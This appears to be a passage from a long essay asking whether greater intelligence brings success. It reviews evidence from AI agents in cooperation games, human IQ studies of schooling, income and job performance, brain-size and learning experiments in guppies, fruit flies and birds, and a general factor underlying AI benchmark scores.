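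Repeated games give a different result. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Newer reasoning models cooperated with generous partners in 91% of rounds, compared with 74% for older models, but with exploitative partners in only 18%. The newer models cooperated no less overall and were better at choosing whom to cooperate with. Contributions don't always decline over time either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models gave more at the end of a shared-fund game than at the start, and only one gave less.

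Some failures don't seem to be strategic. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue by sharing information. The sender lost nothing by sharing. The reasoning model o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When a program answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work. Across eight models, general capability didn't predict success. o3 gained nothing by withholding information, so its behaviour probably reflects its training more than any insight into its own interests.

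Memory can matter as much as reasoning. In one of the dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could recall one earlier round but 25% of the time when it could recall 80. Gemma-3-12B always cooperated in both cases.

### Whether a cleverer agent can bind itself or earn trust

One reply to the farmers example is that Farah would find a way around Gus's suspicion if she were intelligent enough. If she can foresee only the next harvest, she could sign an agreement to share the ten harvests after that, and Gus would accept because she would know no more about those harvests than he did. But the agreement is useful only if somebody will enforce it, and intelligence alone doesn't ensure that.

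Farah could also try to earn trust by sharing every year, which would bring her about 71 over ten harvests. If she instead shared only when her own crop was about to fail, and Gus stopped sharing once he noticed, she would end up with more only if he took at least six years to notice. He would probably notice much sooner, since it is easy to spot a partner who refuses to share in exactly the years when her crop is good.

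Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of solution. They proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, enforceable contracts, a trusted mediator or enough repetition can make that outcome an equilibrium too. Universal defection is still an equilibrium in their games, so the players have to find the better one. On a scale from 0% for universal defection to 100% for full cooperation, the models averaged 7% without any help, 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners, 70% with a mediator and 80% with contracts. They averaged only 23% to 32% when partners changed every round and the models could see one another's records.

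More capable models gained most from the help. With a mediator, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while GPT-4o scored 24%. This supports the reply, since the same models had defected when they had no way to bind themselves. The models also wrote the contracts and voted on them. But the researchers' software enforced whatever the models agreed, and Farah can't supply that enforcement herself.

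Repeated play is a weaker solution when both sides know which round is last. In the final round of de Melo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners and Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them, although both understood the game. A partner who knew it was facing GPT-5.2 would have a reason to defect first. So whether a capable agent deserves trust depends on its goals as well as its intelligence.

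Competition can increase or reduce cooperation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who copied the AI strategies of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. Tewolde and colleagues found that similar pressure reduced cooperation when players could not enforce it, but raised it to between 90% and 100% when they had contracts, mediators or repeated play. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that contributions to a shared fund collapsed during one system's training and only partly recovered, but stayed near the maximum when agents could punish each other.

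### How common such situations are

None of these experiments shows how often greater intelligence is a disadvantage in ordinary life, because the researchers chose games in which cooperation is difficult. Small changes to a game can reverse the result. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, let seven small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for cars. Groups that could learn and adapt overloaded the resource more than simple groups did when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, but less when it had room for more than that. Even when the resource was scarcest and almost always overloaded, some of the adaptive agents did very well individually.

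Whether people show or hide their ability is a rough clue to how others respond to it. Job applicants usually advertise theirs, which suggests that employers' trust in able people outweighs their wariness of them. Card counters hide theirs because casinos refuse to deal to players they expect to lose to. Employers and casinos react differently because an employer can share in what a clever worker produces, while a casino can only lose money to a clever gambler.

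Better evidence would come from a representative sample of real dealings, such as loans, house sales and job contracts. Researchers would need to compare three cases: an agent without some ability, an agent that has it secretly, and an agent whose partners know it has it. With AI systems, they could replace one agent with a more capable model and tell only some of its partners. The ability is a disadvantage wherever an agent known to have it earns less than an agent without it. Researchers would need to measure the size of the gains and losses as well as count them, because one refused loan could cost an agent more than it gains from a hundred small sales.

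## Whether more intelligent people succeed more often

The claim is easiest to test on people. Researchers have measured the intelligence of hundreds of thousands of young people and looked up their grades, jobs and incomes years later. The tests measure mental abilities such as memory and reasoning rather than success in life, so high scorers are not guaranteed to do better.

### What the tests have in common

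People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and finding the next shape in a pattern. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found positive correlations in all of them. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the correlations between scores on four tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

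The common factor behind these correlations, *g*, accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and luck on the day. If people take two quite different sets of tests, the *g* from one set correlates highly with the *g* from the other, so *g* doesn't depend much on which tests researchers choose.

Nobody knows what causes *g*. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two possibilities. *g* could be one thing that affects scores on many different tests, as temperature affects the readings of several thermometers. Or it could only summarise those scores, as an economic index summarises many numbers without causing any company to do well.

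Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 40 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share 16 on average, which is enough for a correlation of 0.4, even though no process is needed for every test. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) defend a modern version. They think many different tests depend on the same few attention processes, and that a weakness in these holds people back however good their other abilities are.

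Van der Maas and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to reason, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simple version of their model with two abilities, each settles at a limit of its own plus a contribution from the other:

vocabulary = its own limit + 0.2 × reasoning

reasoning = its own limit + 0.2 × vocabulary

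If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, vocabulary and reasoning will still correlate at about 0.38.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about 18 months apart. Those with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and the reverse was also true. A model in which the two abilities strengthen each other fitted the changes better than one with a single underlying cause. Critics reply that *g* is already stable at the age of three, when abilities have had little time to affect each other. They also object to Thomson's theory because some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*. Van der Maas and colleagues reject the first criticism and doubt the evidence for the second, but accept that all three explanations could be partly right.

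Test scores can predict success equally well whichever explanation is correct. But if *g* is a single cause, raising it would help with every kind of task. If it is more like an index of several processes, improving one process might help only with the tasks that use it.

### School, occupation and income

Suppose test scores correlate at 0.3 with some measure of success, and both follow a bell curve. If you pick two people at random, the one with the higher score will also be the more successful about 60% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. For a correlation *r*, the general formula is:

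chance that the higher scorer does better = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The chance is better if the two scores are far apart. With the same correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 115 will be more successful than someone with an IQ of 85 about 67% of the time.

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and followed them into adulthood. The table shows its approximate results and the highest correlation that Deary and colleagues report between intelligence tests at about age 11 and national school exams at 16.

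| Measure of success | Correlation with test scores | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results at 16 | up to 0.8 | up to 80% |
| Level of education | 0.55 | 69% |
| Status of occupation | 0.45 | 65% |
| Income | 0.20 | 56% |

More intelligent people succeed more often, but the advantage is large at school and small in income. One likely reason is that exams resemble intelligence tests, while income also depends on what work people choose and what others will pay for it. Strenze found that parents' social status and school grades predicted success almost as well as intelligence did.

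In *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, childhood intelligence correlated at 0.62 with years of education. It was also related to income and status throughout working life, but education was more strongly related to both. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compared two generations of Americans and found that ability had similar effects on education and occupation in both generations.

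Intelligence is also related to health. According to Deary and colleagues, people who score 15 IQ points higher in youth typically have a 20–25% lower risk of dying over the following decades. The correlation is only 0.15 to 0.2, because over most such periods most people survive whatever their score.

### The dispute over job performance

The best-known estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance is 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Two statistical corrections raised it from 0.28, the correlation between scores on an American government test and supervisors' ratings of workers.

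Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and random errors in their ratings make any real relationship look weaker than it is. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. Correcting for these errors by dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36.

The other correction was for restriction of range. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees will all have similar scores, and the small differences between them won't predict much. The test might still have been very good at predicting which applicants would do the job well. Hunter assumed that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, which raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51.

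In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the employers in these studies hadn't used the test to choose anyone. Most of the people who took it already had the job, and the employers never saw the scores of the rest. Hiring could therefore restrict the range of scores only indirectly, through the methods the employers did use.

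The size of the correction depends heavily on how a firm chooses whom to hire. Suppose it hires the top half of its applicants. If it ranks them by the test, the standard deviation of scores (their spread) falls by 40%, and the correction raises the correlation by about two thirds. If it ranks them by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls by only 8%, and the correction raises the correlation by about 9%. Sackett and colleagues found no common hiring method that correlated with ability tests at much more than 0.5. Hunter's assumption would have required a correlation of at least 0.8.

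Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction for range restriction and added other American and European studies, which gave a correlation of 0.31 between ability test scores and job performance. Schmidt and Hunter had given ability tests and structured interviews the same value, 0.51, but structured interviews came first in the new ranking. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had used the old corrections themselves and taught them to their students.

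A follow-up, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), found a correlation of only 0.22 in data from this century. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, however, argues that correcting for restricted range is appropriate even when firms test people they already employ, and denies that the true figure is much lower than earlier researchers reported. Some critics say that an average over all jobs is misleading because intelligence matters more in complex work. Deary and colleagues agree that it matters more there, but only somewhat more.

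Hunter's correction is hard to defend because it is valid only if employers chose people almost as if they had seen the test scores. But making no correction probably gives too low a figure, since some range restriction is likely, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge. The true figure for the older studies is therefore probably a little above 0.31. In practice, the dispute is about whether the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker 57%, 60% or 67% of the time.

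### Whether the benefit stops at the top

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) analyzed data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in Britain and the United States. For most outcomes, either success rose steadily with ability over the whole range or ability made practically no difference at any level. They found almost no support for the belief that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. There are exceptions for particular outcomes. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that people of average ability had the most debt, while those with low and high ability had the least.

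*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

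However, Brown and colleagues looked at how successful people of a given ability become, while Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people with a given wage are. Suppose that out of 1,000 fairly able men, 80 become well paid and another 20 very well paid, and that out of ten exceptionally able men, eight become well paid and two very well paid. One man in 11 in each pay group is exceptionally able, so average ability is no higher in the top group. But an exceptionally able man is ten times as likely as a fairly able one to get into either group. The plateau means that ability didn't determine which of the well-paid men earned the most.

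Luck could explain this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Moderately skilled people are far more common than extremely skilled ones, so moderately skilled people who had a lucky start can outnumber the extremely skilled at the top. The most successful people can then be less skilled on average than those just below them.

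Neighbouring Finland and Norway have no such plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar military records from Finland and found that average ability rose increasingly steeply towards the top of the earnings scale. Average earnings also rose more steeply among the highest scorers. According to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then studied more than 350,000 men in each of the two countries. In both, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middling earnings, and almost none of these top earners had very low scores.

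Terviö suggested that the Swedish result might come from how the two countries classify business owners' income, or from future high earners in Sweden not trying hard on the test, but could not explain the difference. Until it is explained, the plateau is better treated as a finding about Swedish wages than as a limit on what intelligence can achieve. A Finnish study that Terviö cites is further evidence against a ceiling. About 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual patterns had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men with below-average scores.

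### Doctors, mayors and heads of firms

Barak and Edelman's evidence that leaders aren't exceptionally intelligent comes from another study of Swedish military tests, by Dal Bó and colleagues. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above the mean for all men, and yearly earnings in thousands of kronor.

| Occupation | Average score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
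| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with at least 250 employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score about five IQ points lower. The average mayor scores higher than about 73% of men. If leadership depends on several traits, one would expect leaders to score well but not exceptionally, even if intelligence is as important as any of the other traits.

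The averages also reflect how people are chosen for each occupation. Medical schools select people by their grades, which are closely related to test scores, but voters don't see candidates' grades. A high average among doctors therefore doesn't prove that intelligence is more useful to a doctor than to a mayor. It is fairer to compare people who do similar work. Among heads of firms, the average score rises from 0.4 in small firms to 0.85 in large ones, which suggests that intelligence helps people reach the top of a large firm, or helps their firms grow.

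### Family background, motivation and the human range

A correlation between intelligence and success doesn't prove that one causes the other. Having well-off parents might lead to both higher intelligence scores and better jobs. Comparing siblings helps test this, because they grow up in the same family. *The association between cognitive ability and body mass index* did this for weight. Teenagers with higher scores tended to have a lower body mass index as adults, but the difference almost disappeared between siblings. Something siblings share, such as their parents' circumstances, probably explained most of it. Careers may be different, but the result is a reason to be cautious about correlations between people from different families.

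Success can also raise intelligence. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* found that time at school raises intelligence test scores. Testing people before they leave school reduces this problem. Deary and colleagues think that intelligence probably leads people to stay in education longer, and that staying longer has a smaller effect on intelligence.

Other traits could explain part of the link between intelligence and success. The Finnish army also gives recruits a questionnaire about traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Terviö found that the results correlated at 0.41 with intelligence test scores and had almost the same relationship with earnings as those scores did. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) used a psychologist's interview to measure such traits in Swedish men. Men who were unemployed or earned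 very little tended to lack these traits more than they lacked intelligence. Above the middle of the earnings scale, intelligence was the better predictor of earnings.

Some selection effects make intelligence look less important than it is. The Finnish military records include about 85% of men with middling or high earnings but only 69% of the lowest-earning tenth. If the missing men tended to have low scores, including them would strengthen the correlation between scores and earnings.

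A more basic limitation is that people differ little in intelligence compared with the differences between people, chimpanzees and machines. Following Hunter's reasoning about restricted range, suppose a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and success is entirely due to the effect of intelligence. If people's intelligence varied three times as widely and nothing else changed, the correlation would be about 0.69. So a weak correlation among people is compatible with intelligence being very important over a wider range. But the calculation assumes that each extra point of intelligence adds as much to success outside the human range as inside it, and no study of people can show that.

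### National averages

Patel, following the economist Garett Jones, claims that a country's average score predicts its success much better than a person's score predicts theirs. The suggested reason is that intelligence benefits other people. On this view, more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better. The experiments in which groups of high scorers kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma provide some support for this.

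A stronger correlation between averages doesn't by itself show such benefits. Suppose each person's income depends a little on their own intelligence and mostly on luck. In a country of millions, good and bad luck cancel out, so average income could follow average intelligence almost perfectly even if nobody gained from anyone else's intelligence. To support Jones's claim, researchers would have to show that an extra point on the national average raises each person's income more than an extra point on their own score does.

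Even that result would have other explanations. Rich countries can afford better schools, and schooling raises scores. Average scores also rose greatly during the 20th century, for reasons that remain unclear, so a national average isn't a fixed trait that predates the country's wealth. The data are also poor. In 2010, Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found that the best-known collection of national scores, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, put the region's average far too low.

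### What would show that intelligence causes success

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that raised some people's intelligence and changed nothing else. Researchers would need a treatment that improves performance on tasks nobody has practised, and whose effects last into adulthood. They would choose at random who receives it, then measure success in many parts of life that they had listed in advance. Extra schooling by itself isn't suitable, because it also brings qualifications and useful contacts, and neither is practice on intelligence tests, because people can learn the tests without getting better at anything else.

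Comparing siblings whose genes predict different test scores can partly substitute for an experiment, because chance decides which of their parents' genes each sibling inherits. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, the genetic effect on tests of acquired knowledge was only about half as large within families. A study of this kind could follow siblings' careers as well as their scores. But genes that affect intelligence may also affect health or personality, so the study couldn't completely isolate the effect of intelligence.

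Any experiment would also have to be large. If a treatment raised scores by five IQ points, and the whole 0.2 correlation between scores and income were due to intelligence, average income would rise by about 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 3,500 people with the treatment and 3,500 without it. If the treatment began in childhood, they would also have to wait decades for the results.

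## Whether intelligence repays its costs in animals

An experiment that raised people's intelligence and then followed their careers would take decades. Researchers can run a similar experiment much faster with short-lived animals by breeding them for mental ability over a few generations, giving them all the same food and surroundings, and counting how many survive and how many offspring they have. Natural selection works through survival and offspring, so these counts measure success without the judgments needed to compare human careers.

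Breeding experiments can also show the drawbacks of intelligence. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In *When It Pays To Be Dumb*, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2004) points out that an animal could use that energy for muscle, warmth or fighting disease, and that a trait can vanish from a population if its drawbacks are too great.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

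Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred small tropical fish for larger or smaller brains. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let 75 pairs breed at least twice, then weighed the parents' brains and compared them with the weight expected for fish of that length. They started one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their size, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. They did this with three separate sets of 75 pairs, in case one line differed by chance. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, while body size was the same.

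The large-brained females did better in a learning task, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues' *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), large-brained males learned more quickly how to get through a maze to a female.

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large- and small-brained males and females. Once the fish had settled in, the researchers added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept about 60 guppies in separate tanks, with plenty of food and no predators, until they died.

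| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Average lifespan without predators | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive the predator than small-brained females. The difference between the males could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males gained nothing because they are also more colourful and so easier to see. Without predators, small-brained fish of both sexes lived 22% longer than large-brained fish, perhaps because a larger brain leaves less energy for maintaining the body.

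These experiments don't show which line would leave more descendants. The large-brained females' advantage in survival would be offset if each survivor had 13% fewer young, and the researchers counted only the original adults in the streams. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, warned against applying the findings on the drawbacks of larger brains to other species before researchers had tried similar experiments on them, particularly on mammals such as mice.

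### Whether larger brains mean greater intelligence

The guppy experiments selected for brain size, which is only a rough guide to intelligence. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the females' results showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). The males' success in the maze supports that interpretation. But in a later task where the correct choice kept switching, brain size didn't predict the learning strategies of the 96 females tested (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*). By then the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 15% in relative brain size and 12% in number of neurons.

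Guppies bred for large brains also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. Either trait could help a female escape a predator even if she hadn't learned anything about it.

Tests of learning can mislead too. Zimmer describes an experiment with fish from four streams in Panama. Fish from above the waterfalls, where there are few predators, solved mazes twice as fast as fish from below. The researchers proposed that upstream fish can concentrate on finding the best place to feed, while downstream fish have to learn where predators and hiding places are, and so explored more of the maze. The slower fish may have been learning more, but about things the test didn't reward.

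### Fruit flies bred for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, avoided the problem of brain size by selecting for learning itself. They gave flies orange and pineapple to lay eggs on, with a nasty-tasting chemical added to one. They later offered both fruits without the chemical and bred from flies that still avoided the one that had tasted bad. They switched the chemical to the other fruit in the next generation, so an inborn dislike of orange would not have helped. Over 51 generations, the flies became much better at learning.

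In Mery and Kawecki's *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), larvae from the fast-learning lines competed with other larvae for a limited supply of yeast, and fewer of them survived to adulthood. Their survival was lower whether or not they ever used their ability to learn. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004), Mery and Kawecki reported a separate disadvantage from using that ability.

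Learning can also shorten life. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies bred for long lives were almost 40% worse at learning when young, and that breeding them for learning shortened their lives. But the drawbacks differ between species. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs as other wasps. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

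Even within one species, the benefit of intelligence depends on what the animals have to do. Male fruit flies normally search for mates and fight over them. According to Zimmer (2014), Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki kept males monogamous for a few dozen generations, and later males were worse at learning. Competition for mates may therefore be one of the main reasons learning benefits male flies on balance.

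### Survival in the wild

Laboratory animals face only the dangers that researchers choose. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, compared brain size with the yearly death rates of adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species. They adjusted for body size because larger birds have larger brains anyway. A cockatoo, for example, weighs about the same as a willow ptarmigan but has a brain three or four times as large (Harvard Gazette, *Big brains better for birds*, 2007).

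Species with larger relative brains had lower death rates, even after the researchers allowed for region and for how closely the species were related. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) compared 384 species and similarly found that birds with larger relative brains lived longer. The usual explanation is that flexible behaviour protects birds from unfamiliar dangers. But long life could also favour large brains, because a species that already lives long and safely has more time to grow a large brain and more years to use what it learns.

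Studies within a species avoid some of these problems. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that tested individual animals' cognition and then recorded their survival, reproduction or a proxy for them. Of 211 relationships between test performance and these outcomes, 149 weren't statistically significant, 48 favoured the better performers and 14 favoured the worse ones.

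If mental ability made no difference and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, chance would produce about five significant results in each direction. The actual results therefore lean towards ability being useful. However, studies with more animals were less likely to find any effect, which suggests that some of the smaller studies were published because of chance findings. Effects on survival were more common than effects on reproduction, perhaps because most studies of reproduction covered only part of an animal's breeding life.

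A disadvantage in one part of an animal's life can cancel an advantage in another. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) describes how female great tits that solved a problem laid more eggs than other females but deserted their nests more often, so they gained little or nothing overall. Pheasant chicks that were slow to reverse something they had learned survived better than quick ones.

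It is also unclear whether animals benefit from general ability or from particular skills. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice and found that particular skills, such as solving problems and resisting impulses, were associated with longer survival, while a combined intelligence score was not. Among the studies Madden and colleagues reviewed, though, broad abilities such as problem solving were more likely to show an effect than narrow ones such as short-term spatial memory.

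Intelligence can be important to a species even if it is only weakly related to success among its members. As Sol and colleagues note, if every member can solve the problems it meets, differences in ability won't affect survival, even though the species couldn't live without that ability. Other traits can also hide the effect of intelligence. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, says that body size and condition contribute most to reproductive success.

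### Klotz's argument from extinction

Each of these studies either covers at most a few dozen generations or compares living species. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence is an advantage over millions of years. Cyanobacteria, which are single-celled, have existed for about 3 billion years, horseshoe crabs for 450 million and sharks for 400 million, compared with about 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*.

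Klotz adds that mass extinctions haven't spared clever species. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76% of species died out, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards. Intelligence also creates dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and Klotz thinks no other way of surviving has endangered the species that rely on it like this.

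Klotz measures success by persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts before it dies out. Klotz argues that the usual measures, technology and control over nature, are products of intelligence and so guarantee that intelligence ranks first. Persistence applies equally to bacteria and people, and an extinct species can't achieve anything more. Klotz accepts that other measures are reasonable. Plants and bacteria far outweigh people in total mass, but few large animals live in as many different places as people do.

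The comparison with sharks is unfair, because sharks are a group of several hundred species and none of those alive today is 400 million years old. People also belong to an old group, the mammals. Comparing single species would be fairer, but *Homo sapiens* is the only living one with general intelligence in Klotz's sense, and we don't yet know how long it will last. Neanderthals had brains about as large and died out, though competition with our own species may have been the cause.

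Klotz's list also includes only lineages that succeeded. A huge number of unintelligent lineages have died out, and the few that lasted longest don't show how well the rest did. Klotz acknowledges this bias but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted hundreds of millions of years, while no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but no generally intelligent lineage appeared early enough to have lasted that long.

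The evidence from mass extinctions is weaker than it looks. Klotz relies on the fact that intelligence isn't on researchers' lists of traits that helped species survive, but it could be missing because nobody tested it. Klotz also concedes that no species alive at the time had anything like human intelligence. Besides, the best general predictor of which groups survived was how widely they had spread, and intelligence allowed people to live on every continent.

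Studies of living species give mixed evidence on whether larger brains help animals survive. Klotz cites a 2016 finding that larger-brained mammals are in greater danger of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Yet *Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates survive better in larger-brained species, and that larger-brained primates and birds have steadier populations, which lowers their risk of extinction.

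Klotz's point about self-made dangers is the hardest to answer. If the risk of extinction stays the same in every century, a species lasts on average:

expected years = 100 ÷ risk per century

An extinction risk of one in a thousand per century gives an average survival of 100,000 years. To match the horseshoe crabs' 450 million years, people would have to keep their total risk below about one in 4.5 million per century. Intelligence might help, for example by letting them deflect asteroids. Klotz thinks intelligence has so far created dangers faster than protection against them. Nobody can measure either rate well enough to say whether that will continue.

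### Stable and changing surroundings

Klotz says intelligence is wasteful in a stable environment, and cites sulphur bacteria that have barely changed shape in 2.3 billion years. Suppose an animal can either be born preferring one of two foods or learn which is good. Learning reduces the number of its offspring by 10% in every generation. The inborn preference has no effect on that number until the good food changes, which halves it in that generation.

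After 20 generations, the learners' numbers are about 12% of what they would have been without any losses. The non-learners' numbers are at 12.5% if the food has changed three times and about 6% if it has changed four times. Learners therefore end up more numerous only if the food changes at least four times in 20 generations. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, the bad fruit changed every generation.

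Wild birds fit this pattern. Sol and colleagues report that species that stay through harsh winters tend to have larger brains for their body size than species that migrate. Mountain chickadees hide food and must find it again in such winters, and those with better spatial memories are more likely to survive. Species that often invent new ways of feeding are also less likely to go extinct when people alter their habitat. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports that small birds in Finland with larger heads were better at avoiding pygmy owls, but only when the risk of attack was high.

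Even in a changing environment, the measures of success can disagree. Natural selection favours the animals that leave the most descendants now, even if their traits make the species more likely to die out later. If clever animals regularly had more offspring than their neighbours, that would show that intelligence did them more good than harm, but it wouldn't answer Klotz. And even if a clever species died out, its cleverer members might have had more offspring than the rest while it lasted.

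## Whether more capable AI systems do better across tasks

AI models are easier to compare than guppies, fruit flies and great tits, which can't all take the same test. Researchers can give hundreds of models identical tasks, get the scores within days, and check whether a model that leads on one kind of task usually leads on others.

### One factor behind most scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) collected scores for 421 model versions on twelve benchmarks, which covered scientific knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional work. The main results come from the 96 versions that had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, about twice the share that *g* accounts for in people.

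Other analyses give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%.

The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Success on harder benchmarks raises a model's score more. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1.

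Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. So if you pick two models at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on the other about three times in four. The chance is closer to even if the two models are similar overall. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared two of the strongest models of September 2026 on nine benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra won five and Fable 5.1 won four.

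Some of the remaining variation also follows a pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variation in benchmark scores, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were relatively good at tasks that require many steps without help, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

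Zhu tested whether the differences between models that an average score misses matter, by predicting each model's scores on four benchmarks of professional work from its other scores. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small and depended on the prediction method, so one number contains most of the information in these benchmarks.

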